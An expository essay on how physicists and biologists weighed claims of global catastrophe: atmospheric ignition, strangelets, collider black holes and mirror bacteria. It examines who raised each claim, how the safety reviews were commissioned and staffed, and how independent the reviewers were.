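# How scientific communities have judged outsiders' claims of catastrophic risk

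## The claims and the physics behind them

Several times since 1942, physicists have had to judge whether a planned bomb test or particle experiment might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, faced the question in public in the summer of 1999. It had just finished building the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for colliding gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. On July 18 the Sunday Times of London ran a story headlined "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". According to *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), an issue of the laboratory's staff newsletter, anxious calls from Australia came in that night, and soon the phones were ringing around the clock.

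John Marburger, the director, replied the next day that responsible scientists had already looked into the matter and concluded there was "no chance" of disaster. He added that he had asked experts to gather the safety arguments into one report. Held (1999), in *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*, reprinted the full statement for a physics mailing list. A father of two small boys wrote to the laboratory to ask why anyone needed a report if there was no chance of disaster. Marburger's reason was that he knew the arguments himself but wanted physicists from outside the laboratory to review them in a single document.

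He was dealing with a catastrophe claim, meaning a claim that a particular activity could kill most or all people, usually by a named mechanism. The formal study he asked for, called a safety review, had precedents. Physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, had examined such a claim about their own weapon. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California had convened a committee over the Bevalac accelerator. The committee's conclusions survive in a one-page position paper. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta 2008) printed it in full after the laboratory searched for a copy and found none. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, later commissioned two reviews of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

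| Case | Feared event | Who raised it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1942–1946 | The heat of an atomic bomb starts fusion that spreads through the air | Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project | Calculations showed energy losses outrunning gains; the first test went ahead in July 1945 |
| Bevalac, 1978–1979 | Super-dense nuclear matter forms, grows and absorbs the Earth | A participant at a 1974 physics conference; the physicist A. S. Goldhaber again in 1977 | The committee agreed unanimously that the matter would not form, and saw no need for special precautions |
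| RHIC, 1999–2000 | A collision makes a black hole, a lump of matter that converts all other matter, or a collapse of empty space | Readers of *Scientific American*, and the physicist who answered them | The reviewers saw no reason for delay; experiments began in 2000 |
| LHC, 2003 and 2008 | The same three events, with most attention in 2008 on black holes | CERN's management, expecting questions; then the press and public in 2007 | Both groups of reviewers found no basis for any conceivable threat |

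### What a collider does

An accelerator uses electric fields to speed up charged particles and magnets to steer them. The Bevalac fired its beam at a stationary target. A collider runs two beams in opposite directions and crosses them, so that less of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. RHIC collides heavy ions, which are atoms of a heavy element without their electrons; a gold ion is a bare nucleus of 79 protons and 118 neutrons. Each proton or neutron contains three quarks, held together by particles called gluons. RHIC was built to collide nuclei so hard that quarks and gluons would move freely for an instant, as they did in the first microseconds after the Big Bang. The LHC mostly collides single protons, in a ring 26.7 kilometers around. Its design energy is seven times what its nearest rival could reach, according to Johnson's law review article *The Black Hole Case*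 (2009).

Some of the fear came from misunderstanding the phrase "highest energy ever." Marburger's reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, pointed out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if total energy were the danger, hitting a fastball would be far riskier than any collider experiment. A fastball carries a little over 100 joules, while two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC together carry about six millionths of a joule. The relevant measure is how concentrated the energy is. If the ball's energy were divided among all its protons and neutrons, each would have roughly ten thousand trillion times less than a proton or neutron in RHIC's beam.

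Other accelerators had already collided elementary particles at higher energies than RHIC's quarks and gluons would have, but RHIC would collide hundreds of quarks at once. The worry about lumps of new matter, which need many quarks in one place, therefore applies particularly to heavy-ion machines, while worries about black holes and the stability of empty space return each time a machine reaches a higher energy.

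Collisions of this kind also happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly bare atomic nuclei, that constantly strike the atmosphere, the Moon and everything else. The most energetic on record had about 10²⁰ electronvolts (a small unit of energy). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that a cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary target needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. The collider reviewers all relied on the cosmic-ray argument, which is that such collisions have already happened many times without disaster. One limitation of this argument is that debris from a cosmic-ray collision usually flies on at high speed, whereas a collider can leave its products almost at rest.

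### The four feared events

Atmospheric ignition would begin inside a nuclear fireball, where nuclei in the air move fast enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse. Nitrogen was the main concern because it makes up most of the air and two nitrogen nuclei release a good deal of energy when they react. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region has to release more energy than it loses. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes what three Manhattan Project scientists wrote in 1946, concluding that the losses always exceed the gains.

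A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, a hypothetical material that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds and normally decay within a tiny fraction of a second. But no two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so quarks under great pressure must fill states of higher and higher energy. At some point it takes less energy for some of them to turn strange and fill a new set of low-energy states. Physicists think this may happen in the cores of neutron stars. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without that pressure. Ordinary nuclei could still exist if he were right, because a nucleus could convert only if many of its quarks turned strange at the same moment.

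Whether a strangelet would be dangerous depends on its lifetime and electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive, and soon surround itself with electrons, like any atom. A negative one would attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter. Even then, Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) explains that absorbing a nucleus might leave the strangelet positive and harmless. It could keep absorbing nuclei only if the negative state were more stable, in which case it might absorb electrons, turn negative again and repeat the cycle. Jaffe and colleagues identified four conditions for danger and thought each unlikely: strange matter has to be stable in bulk, small lumps have to last long enough to matter, a heavy-ion collision has to be able to make one, and its preferred charge has to be negative. The super-dense matter that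 worried people at Berkeley in the 1970s came from a different theory, by T. D. Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick, but the fear was similar, that a new form of matter more stable than nuclei would grow by absorbing them. That scenario required the lump to be electrically neutral.

Vacuum decay is a change in empty space itself. In modern physics the vacuum has structure and can exist in different phases, roughly as water can be liquid or solid. Some theorists have speculated that the present phase is only metastable, like water that stays liquid below freezing until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy phase. The bubble would expand at the speed of light, giving no warning, and would spread beyond the Earth.

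A microscopic black hole would need matter packed so densely that not even light could escape. RHIC's collisions came nowhere near that density. By Kapusta's figures, all the energy of two colliding gold nuclei would have to fit inside a radius of 10⁻³⁴ femtometers, while a single gold nucleus has a radius of 7 femtometers. The LHC could not make black holes either if gravity behaves at tiny distances as Einstein's theory predicts. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong at very short range, so the LHC might produce them. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but when Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2008, no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this process directly. The fear was that a black hole would fail to evaporate, come to rest inside the Earth and slowly absorb matter.

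The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, observed that catastrophe mechanisms of this sort generally rely on phenomena for which no one has found evidence, though known physics does not obviously forbid them. Ignition of the atmosphere is the exception, because nuclear fusion was real and the question was quantitative.

### Outsiders and insiders

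An insider holds a post in the field or institution whose work is in question, and an outsider does not. The alarm over RHIC began with outsiders. In March 1999 *Scientific American* published an article about the collider, and many worried readers sent letters. One feared that the experiment might alter "the underlying nature of things". Another, Walter Wagner, asked about miniature black holes. He wrote that his own calculations put RHIC below the energy needed to create them, but that he might have made a mistake.

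The magazine asked Frank Wilczek, a leading theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to reply. He dismissed the black holes but raised a danger that neither reader had mentioned. He wrote that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might make strangelets, and that one might worry about a strangelet that grew by converting the matter around it. He called that scenario implausible too, but newspapers reported it. In *The Safety of Strangelets*, a later piece for the same magazine, Wong traces the wave of press coverage to this exchange. The claim that dominated the RHIC controversy therefore reached the public through an insider's letter that was meant to reassure. Wilczek then served as one of the four reviewers.

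A scientist could still be an outsider to the calculation he questioned. Percy Bridgman had a Nobel Prize in physics for work on high pressures when he wrote in 1946 to question the safety of exploding an atomic bomb under water, but he described himself as an outsider. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* points out that Otto Rössler, a critic of the LHC, had a medical degree and had worked on chaos theory.

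### Bounds and estimates

A risk estimate is a figure for how probable a catastrophe is. A risk bound is an upper limit on that probability, supported by some argument, and the true probability may be zero. Suppose a woman has eaten at the same café 300 times and never fallen ill. She can argue that the risk per meal is probably below 1 percent, because at 1 percent she would have only about a one in twenty chance of eating 300 meals without falling ill. This bound does not mean that one meal in a hundred is bad, and she would get the same figure whether the kitchen was spotless or was mediocre and had been lucky. To estimate the risk, she would have to inspect the kitchen.

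The figures for vacuum decay at RHIC work the same way. Jaffe and colleagues took a count of about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions between iron nuclei in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. They compared this with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions they expected from RHIC and got a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of disaster. When they counted only gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, the ceiling rose by a factor of ten billion, to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, because the sample was smaller, even though the danger was unchanged.

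People easily mistake an upper bound on a probability for an estimate of it. One widely quoted bound put the chance of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below 1 in 5 million per year. Kapusta objected to reading this figure like lottery odds, because someone eventually wins a lottery, while RHIC could run forever without causing a disaster. The opposite error is to treat a flaw in a bound as evidence that the event is more likely, when the flaw only removes a reason for confidence.

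### What the good outcomes prove

None of the feared events has happened. The atmosphere survived the first bomb test and all the later ones, the Bevalac ran until 1993, RHIC started its experiments in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009. This record is good evidence that the machines were safe, but not that the reviews were careful. If nothing people can build is able to trigger vacuum decay, any committee that approved RHIC would have been right, however careless its review.

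The standard is also higher than physicists are used to. Kent remarks in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that researchers ordinarily drop an idea that has at best a 1 percent chance of being right, since they would get little done otherwise. When the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe, he considers even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high. A reviewer who follows ordinary research habits could fall well short of that standard without realizing it.

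In assessing the risk from black holes in 1999, the RHIC reviewers called it "a pipe dream" that any accelerator in the foreseeable future would bring quantum effects of gravity anywhere near full strength. Within a few years, theorists working on extra dimensions were seriously discussing whether the LHC might do so, and CERN's reviewers had to argue for safety on other grounds. This theoretical work exposed the weak point in the earlier argument; nothing that happened at RHIC had done so. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study by Johnson, describes the physicists' 1999 assurances as "substantially mistaken", but grants that this does not make the LHC dangerous. That seems right, if a little hard on people whose job was to assess RHIC, a much weaker machine for this purpose.

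## Deciding whether a claim deserves a review

Before anyone can review a catastrophe claim, someone with authority over the activity has to decide it is worth the trouble. At Berkeley that decision took more than three years. At a 1974 conference at Bear Mountain, a panel discussed Lee and Wick's super-dense matter, and someone asked, "If this matter could exist, what if it could also grow?" The position paper that Kapusta reprinted mentions a brief discussion but no conclusion, and it does not name the questioner.

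The Bevalac went ahead with beams of carbon and oxygen, and physicists joked that abnormal matter would grow to visible size and drop to the floor of the experimental hall, where someone could weigh it. Kapusta, then a graduate student at Berkeley, recalls that no one took the danger too seriously. Then in November 1977 A. S. Goldhaber, of Stony Brook, mentioned the Bear Mountain exchange at a symposium at the Berkeley laboratory. Bernard Harvey, the associate director in charge of nuclear science there, thought the subject deserved serious consideration. By January 1978 he had convened a committee on it that included Goldhaber.

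The physics hardly changed between 1974 and 1977. Goldhaber's reputation may have helped, but the 1974 questioner was attending a specialist conference and was quite possibly a physicist of similar rank. A more obvious difference is that the 1977 question reached the man responsible for the experiments, when the laboratory was approaching an upgrade that would let the Bevalac accelerate uranium. Kapusta infers from the committee's timing that people worried little about light nuclei and much more about heavy ones.

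### From the letters page to a committee

The RHIC claim started further from the laboratory. Held reproduced the letters that *Scientific American* printed in its July 1999 issue. Michael Cogill, of Coquitlam in British Columbia, worried about making a kind of matter that, as far as anyone knew, had not existed since the early universe, but he named no mechanism for a disaster. Walter Wagner suggested one based on Stephen Hawking's proposal in the 1970s that the young universe contained miniature black holes. Wagner reasoned that a violent enough collision might make another, which would sink toward the center of the Earth and devour the planet "within minutes".

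RHIC fell far short of the energy this would take. Robert Jaffe, a theorist at MIT, told *Newsday* that its energies were about 17 orders of magnitude below those at which gravity matters in quantum physics. In his published reply to the letter writers, Frank Wilczek said scientists had to take such possibilities very seriously because a mistake could be devastating, and he pointed out that Enrico Fermi and others had checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He then raised the strangelet and compared the feared reaction to "ice-9", the fictional substance in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches.

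The *Sunday Times* story of July 18, by Jonathan Leake, covered both black holes and strangelets. Kapusta, who disliked doomsday stories, did not consider it inflammatory and found that everything in it had already appeared in a physics journal or in *Scientific American*. The story quoted John Nelson, a physicist at Birmingham, who called any risk "astonishingly unlikely" but said he could not prove there was none. When Kapusta recounted this in a talk six years later, a man in the audience shouted that he was John Nelson and that the paper had misquoted him. An editorial alongside the story accused scientists of acting first and asking questions later. The Monday after the story ran, a reporter asked Brookhaven, apparently seriously, whether its collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane.

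By both accounts of the timing, Brookhaven acted before the *Sunday Times* story ran, so the story is unlikely to have forced its decision. The newspaper reported that John Marburger had set up a committee the week before. Marburger told *Newsday* that he had decided several weeks earlier to ask a few leading physicists for a "white paper" on why the wilder speculation was not credible. If the newspaper's date is right, a reporter's questions could still have hurried him. If Marburger's is right, he was more likely responding to the sort of speculation that had reached *Scientific American*.

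Publicity raised the stakes of the review. The day after the story, Marburger publicly promised to post the finished report on the laboratory's website well before RHIC reached the energies in question. Scott Cullen, of an activist group critical of Brookhaven's environmental record, told *Newsday* that the laboratory's recent troubles had left many residents unwilling to discount anything they read about it. According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*, Leake thought the laboratory alone was to blame for the outcry.

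### Merit and standing

Both laboratories acted on dangers already described in published theory. Lee and Wick had described the one considered at the Bevalac. Witten and, separately, Edward Farhi and Jaffe had published work in 1984 on strange matter, the danger considered at RHIC. Even Cogill's vague fear of altering "the underlying nature of things" resembles vacuum decay, which theorists had discussed in print since the early 1980s, and Marburger's reviewers examined it. Black holes were the exception, since no accepted theory predicted that RHIC could produce one. The reviewers addressed that worry too, presumably because people had read about it.

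The influence of a claimant's standing is harder to assess, because insiders are the people who know which dangers the literature allows. Wagner proposed a mechanism that failed by 17 orders of magnitude, while Wilczek, in his reply, named one that took real work to exclude. A laboratory that listened to Wilczek and ignored Wagner would have favored both the person with higher status and the stronger claim, so nobody could have told from its behavior whether status or merit had counted.

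A few hints suggest that status mattered in itself. Arnold Bodmer published the idea of collapsed nuclei in 1971, three years before Lee and Wick, but physicists usually credit Lee and Wick, one of whom had a Nobel Prize. Kapusta mentions this but doesn't explain it. Goldhaber and Wilczek each sat on the committee that examined the danger he had raised, while Wagner and Cogill got an answer in a magazine. The record is small, but it suggests that the content of a claim largely determined which danger got serious study, and that an insider had to bring the claim to someone who could order the study.

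### Anyone can invent a disaster

Institutions would have no time for other work if they had to examine every catastrophe that someone can describe. Critics raised this objection to *Probing the Improbable*, by the philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), which argues that a tiny probability in a safety report means little if the report itself has a larger chance of being wrong. The critics said this argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can strictly disprove that doing so will destroy the world.

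They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Without one, it seems just as likely that *not* dropping the pencil would be fatal. Both choices therefore have the same expected deaths (the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill), so the risk gives no reason to prefer either. A collider is different because someone has described how running it could cause harm, and there is no comparable account of how leaving it off would be equally dangerous.

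This works for pencils, but it depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". When Schneier (2009), in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, posted the paper's abstract on his security blog, a reader named Rob Adams supplied a mechanism by which a pencil could cause a catastrophe. In his "pencilet" scenario, the lowest-energy state of all matter is a pencil, and a pencil that hits the ground fast enough will convert the universe. Adams gave the physicists' case against pencilets a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets a 1 in 10 chance of being real if it was. With 6 billion people alive, he put the expected deaths in the millions. The correct product is 60,000, which is still a large number.

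Anyone can invent a mechanism for catastrophe. The strangelet differs from the pencilet because physicists arrived at strange matter while studying how quarks behave, rather than while looking for a danger. They can also use the same theory to work out what else would have to be true for strange matter to be dangerous. Ord and his coauthors do not spell out a test based on this difference. Outsiders would often struggle to meet such a test because they rarely know the relevant theory, and a real danger that lies beyond existing theory would fail it.

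One weakness of the cancellation is that having no idea which of two actions is riskier does not show that their risks are equal. With Ord and colleagues' 6.5 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion difference in the probability of catastrophe comes to 6.5 expected deaths, and no one can claim to know the dangers of pencils that precisely. The same reasoning is also too easy to extend to other risks. Another of Schneier's readers argued that *failing* to run the LHC might cause human extinction, because its physics could lead to some technology that people later need to survive. If such a speculative possibility counts, the collider's risk cancels out just as the pencil's does.

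A third reader, Carlo Graziani, wanted to drop the whole category. He wrote that earthquakes and meteors leave data, whereas worrying about an event with no evidence for it, only because it would be horrible, repeats Pascal's wager. That rule is too broad. The physicists at Los Alamos had no data on atomic explosions in air before the first one, but they were right to do the calculation, and they could do it because they knew something about the parts of the process.

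The pencil objection is strongest against a ban. A laboratory director who receives a letter warning of a catastrophe only has to decide whether to ask a few people to spend some time on the claim.

### A warning from inside biology

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024, warned against building mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Some of its 38 authors had hoped to build them. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. On its own, it would function just as an ordinary bacterium does, but it would interact very differently with other living things.

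Adamala and colleagues argued that a mirror bacterium might multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them, recognizing them largely through molecules that fit natural shapes. In experiments, immune cells had trouble cutting up mirror proteins for inspection, and the proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It would still need food, but common species such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that no one do research aimed at making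 mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for it.

Others had raised the danger long before. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the warning to 1992, when a team made the first mirror-image protein and chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. *Wired* magazine ran a similar warning in 2010. Synthetic biologists did not seriously consider either warning, because the technology seemed so remote. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days to find exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation and recommended mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, remembers that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were present.

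Someone at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the funder began paying for biosecurity work, including on mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Esvelt became alarmed but knew he was not an expert in several of the fields involved. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would tell him he was wrong. Relman then did the same with ecologists and immunologists. From late 2023 a growing group treated the danger as a hypothesis and tried to falsify it.

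Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, first reasoned that mammals can make antibodies against any shape, so "Who cares if it's a mirror?" When he looked closer, he saw that the trouble would start earlier, because the cells that first detect an invader rely on receptors that are handed. Most of the people who wrote the *Science* article say that they too began as skeptics. CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* reports that Relman later told a Stanford audience they had hoped for a fatal flaw in their logic and "could not find one". They published their reasoning in a 299-page technical report, detailed enough for other specialists to challenge.

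Wagner had no colleagues in the field to recruit and no research of his own to give up. Kate Adamala, by contrast, had shared a grant to explore mirror-life technologies, and Glass concluded that his 20 years of work on synthetic cells might be leading toward a catastrophe. A warning is easier to believe when the people giving it have something to lose by it. Before publishing, members of the group also briefed the White House, the National Security Agency and the main US funders of biology, among others.

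The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also raised their concern early. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, whereas the collider critics were objecting to finished machines that other people's careers depended on. The scientists thought that the benefits of making mirror bacteria were limited and mostly obtainable by other means. They asked for no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs. Most biologists would therefore give up very little by agreeing with them, which probably explains part of their success.

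The response was quick by the standards of science policy. After a meeting in February 2025 at Asilomar, in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that no one should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that year that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of making it. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. According to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. By November the research organization RAND had published a primer for officials, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues'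 *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

Much of this activity has a common origin, so it may not be independent confirmation. Matthew Nicotra, who helped write the RAND guide, also signed the *Science* article. Some of that article's authors helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The nonprofit asked the US National Academies, an advisory body, to hold their September 2025 workshop. Without a funder looking for catastrophic risks, the warning might have gone no further than the Purdue chemists took it, but such a funder is also more likely than most to believe it has found one.

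Some scientists still dispute the danger of mirror bacteria. In *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Other critics note that some sugars on the surface of microbes already come in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognizes both. Speakers quoted in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) said significant evidence for assessing the threat was still lacking.

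Scientists now disagree mostly about how close research should come to creating a mirror organism. Adamala would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop one because it might make useful medicines more efficiently. Even Ellington, who had put the danger to humanity at about "position 382" on his list, suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

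### Questions for whoever receives the letter

Judging by these cases, a laboratory, funder or agency that receives a catastrophe claim could usefully ask:

- What are the steps from the activity to the disaster, and which of them can a specialist check quickly? One comparison of energies was enough to answer Wagner. Cogill's letter gave nobody anything to compare.
- Does the mechanism come from a theory that people hold for some other reason?
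- Has anyone competent tried to refute it, and did they write down the result? A brief discussion at a conference is not enough.
- Which experts are missing? The 2019 workshop had plenty of talent but nobody who studied how infections work.
- Would the answer be the same if a Nobel laureate had sent the letter, or if a stranger had?
- How long is it until the activity starts, and could anyone reverse the harm?

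Reviewing a bad claim takes little work. Harvey's committee needed a day and a half. The alarm a review causes can be a bigger problem, since people may take it as a sign that there is something to fear, as the worried father who wrote to Brookhaven did. If the review leads to restrictions, they may block medicines of the kind Zhu hopes to make. Dismissing a sound claim could allow a catastrophe that kills everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Even if that doesn't happen, dismissing the claim wastes time. Governments in the United States, China and Germany funded work on mirror biology after the Purdue chemists had published their warning and before anyone had checked it properly.

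With stakes this uneven, an institution should need very little persuading to check a claim and much more to stop the work. It should also publish what it finds. Berkeley's one-page paper never circulated widely. In 1993 two physicists, Subal Das Gupta and Gary Westfall, reviewed the Bevalac's results for *Physics Today*. At Kapusta's suggestion, they mentioned that meetings had taken place "behind closed doors" to decide whether to abort the experiments, and added that fortunately no disaster had yet occurred. The FBI, which was then hunting the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to scientists, put both men on a watch list of possible targets. Westfall let agents search his mail until a month after the Unabomber's arrest, and they found no bombs.

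## Choosing reviewers and judging their independence

Critics of the collider reviews complained that the reviewers were not independent, and defenders replied that they were, but "independent" can mean several things. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* sharply criticizes the physicists who vouched for RHIC, three of whom worked at CERN. It also thanks CERN for financial support and carries a CERN preprint number. If independence were judged by funding alone, Kent would not count as independent of CERN.

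It helps to ask five questions separately. Who appointed the reviewers and wrote the question they had to answer? Who pays them, either for the review or for their ordinary research? Do they want the results the experiment would produce? Do they share the assumptions of the field under scrutiny, and so risk all overlooking the same thing? And who decides what the public gets to read? A retired particle physicist may have no money at stake but still think exactly as her former colleagues do, while a statistician on the laboratory's payroll may think differently from the physicists but depend on the laboratory for income.

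### Who sat on the panels

The study of atmospheric ignition at Los Alamos would fail on every count. Edward Teller had raised the danger, and he and two others who had also worked on the bomb project wrote the 1946 report that dismissed it. The government controlled the document. Kent could read it freely online when he first drafted his paper, but by 2003 the laboratory had closed access, which he attributed to security fears after September 11, 2001. Before the first test, at least, the project had little choice of reviewers because it could not tell outsiders about the bomb.

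In 1978, Bernard Harvey recruited Berkeley's Bevalac committee, sat on it and received its report. Of the other six members that Kapusta lists, Miklos Gyulassy worked at the laboratory, Luis Alvarez had retired from it, and Kinsey Anderson directed the space sciences laboratory on the neighboring university campus. Only A. Kerman of MIT, A. S. Goldhaber of Stony Brook and T. D. Lee of Columbia came from farther away. Lee had first proposed the super-dense matter at issue, and Goldhaber had revived the worry about it, so the committee did include people with reason to take the idea seriously.

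The seven talked behind closed doors for a day and a half. The surviving paper is a revision dated May 1979, sixteen months after the meeting. It gives its reasons in a few short paragraphs with no calculations, so another physicist could not check it. The laboratory had no copy, so Kapusta got his from a fellow physicist, Arthur Poskanzer.

John Marburger did better at Brookhaven, choosing four physicists from outside his own staff: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek. They knew the subject about as well as anyone. Jaffe had helped develop the theory of strange matter, and Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator. But all four had research grants from the Department of Energy, which was also paying for RHIC. That would have been hard to avoid, because the department supports so much of American particle physics.

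Marburger also set the panel's question. He wanted one report bringing together the safety arguments on each scenario, according to Jaffe and colleagues. A panel could deliver that without looking for new ways that RHIC might cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* warns that the framing of a risk question can insulate an experiment from challenge. The panel did go somewhat beyond its instructions, since it made new calculations and believed it was the first to study the consequences of strangelets in detail.

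Luciano Maiani, then CERN's director-general, set up the LHC Safety Study Group. According to Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, all but one of its members came from outside CERN. Cartlidge presents the group as a response to new ideas about black holes in 2002, but it was probably older, because Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, was already writing about a CERN committee on the subject by early 2001. The group reported in 2003, so its members may have had two years or more, compared with a day and a half at Berkeley.

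In 2007 CERN's management set up the next panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, to review and update the 2003 arguments. John Ellis and four colleagues wrote its report. Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann worked in CERN's own theory division, while Igor Tkachev was at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Their treatment of black holes relied on a long technical paper that Mangano had written with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, so Mangano was partly vouching for his own work. CERN may have thought that an update needed less independence than the original review. If so, the timing was awkward, because public anxiety about the LHC was much greater than in 2003.

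CERN responded by adding a second layer of review. The president of the CERN Council, in which the member governments are represented, asked for an independent opinion from the Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 scientists from outside CERN who advise the Council. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five who did the detailed work: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. 't Hooft had a Nobel Prize, and Braun-Munzinger had published on whether nuclear collisions could produce strange matter. According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008), the five took their conclusions to the full committee, which approved them unanimously, and the Council heard the result on June 20. In a press release on September 5, just before the first beam, CERN (2008)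 announced that a peer-reviewed journal had published the safety report.

The five seem to have read carefully. They noted, for example, that the main argument about black holes would need more work before anyone applied it to a much more powerful collider. However, they list only two documents as their material, the safety report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano, and both came from the side they were supposed to be checking. Their opinion doesn't mention any meeting with a critic or any paper by one.

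| Panel | Who chose it | Members | Ties to the machine | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevalac committee, 1978 | Harvey, head of nuclear science at the laboratory | Seven, including Harvey | Two worked at the laboratory and one had retired from it | One page, which hardly circulated |
| RHIC committee, 1999 | Marburger, the laboratory's director | Four, none on Brookhaven's staff | All had grants from the department funding RHIC | A full report online, then a revised version in a journal |
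| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | Maiani, CERN's director-general | All but one from outside CERN | Work in a field that depends heavily on CERN | A full report |
| LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008 | CERN's management | Five | Four worked in CERN's theory division | A full report, a plain-language summary and a journal article |
| Scientific Policy Committee panel, 2008 | The committee, after a request from the Council's president | Five outside scientists | All advised CERN's governing body | A four-page opinion |

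Reviewers from outside CERN can be less independent of it than they seem. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson puts the number officially involved in its experiments at nearly 9,000. A professor in another country may never have been paid by CERN but still need the LHC for the next twenty years of her work. The panels also consisted of physicists, and none included a specialist in assessing risk.

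### The charge of self-interest

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, discussed the RHIC review in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Kapusta's summary, Posner was concerned that the four reviewers had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead.

Physicists had already made similar complaints. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, accepted that the reviewers were competent and acted in good faith, and he was not seriously worried about RHIC himself. But he objected to the atmosphere around the reviews. Most of the colleagues he spoke to privately seemed to him more concerned about public relations than about presenting the facts with complete objectivity. Although these discussions had helped him, he left the colleagues' names out of his acknowledgments to avoid any hint that they agreed with him, which suggests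 he thought the association might embarrass them.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent objected mainly to how reviewers were chosen. Nobody had settled in advance how small a risk of global catastrophe had to be to be acceptable, so the decision depended on the personal standards of "scientists whom those in charge of experimental facilities choose to consult". He wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

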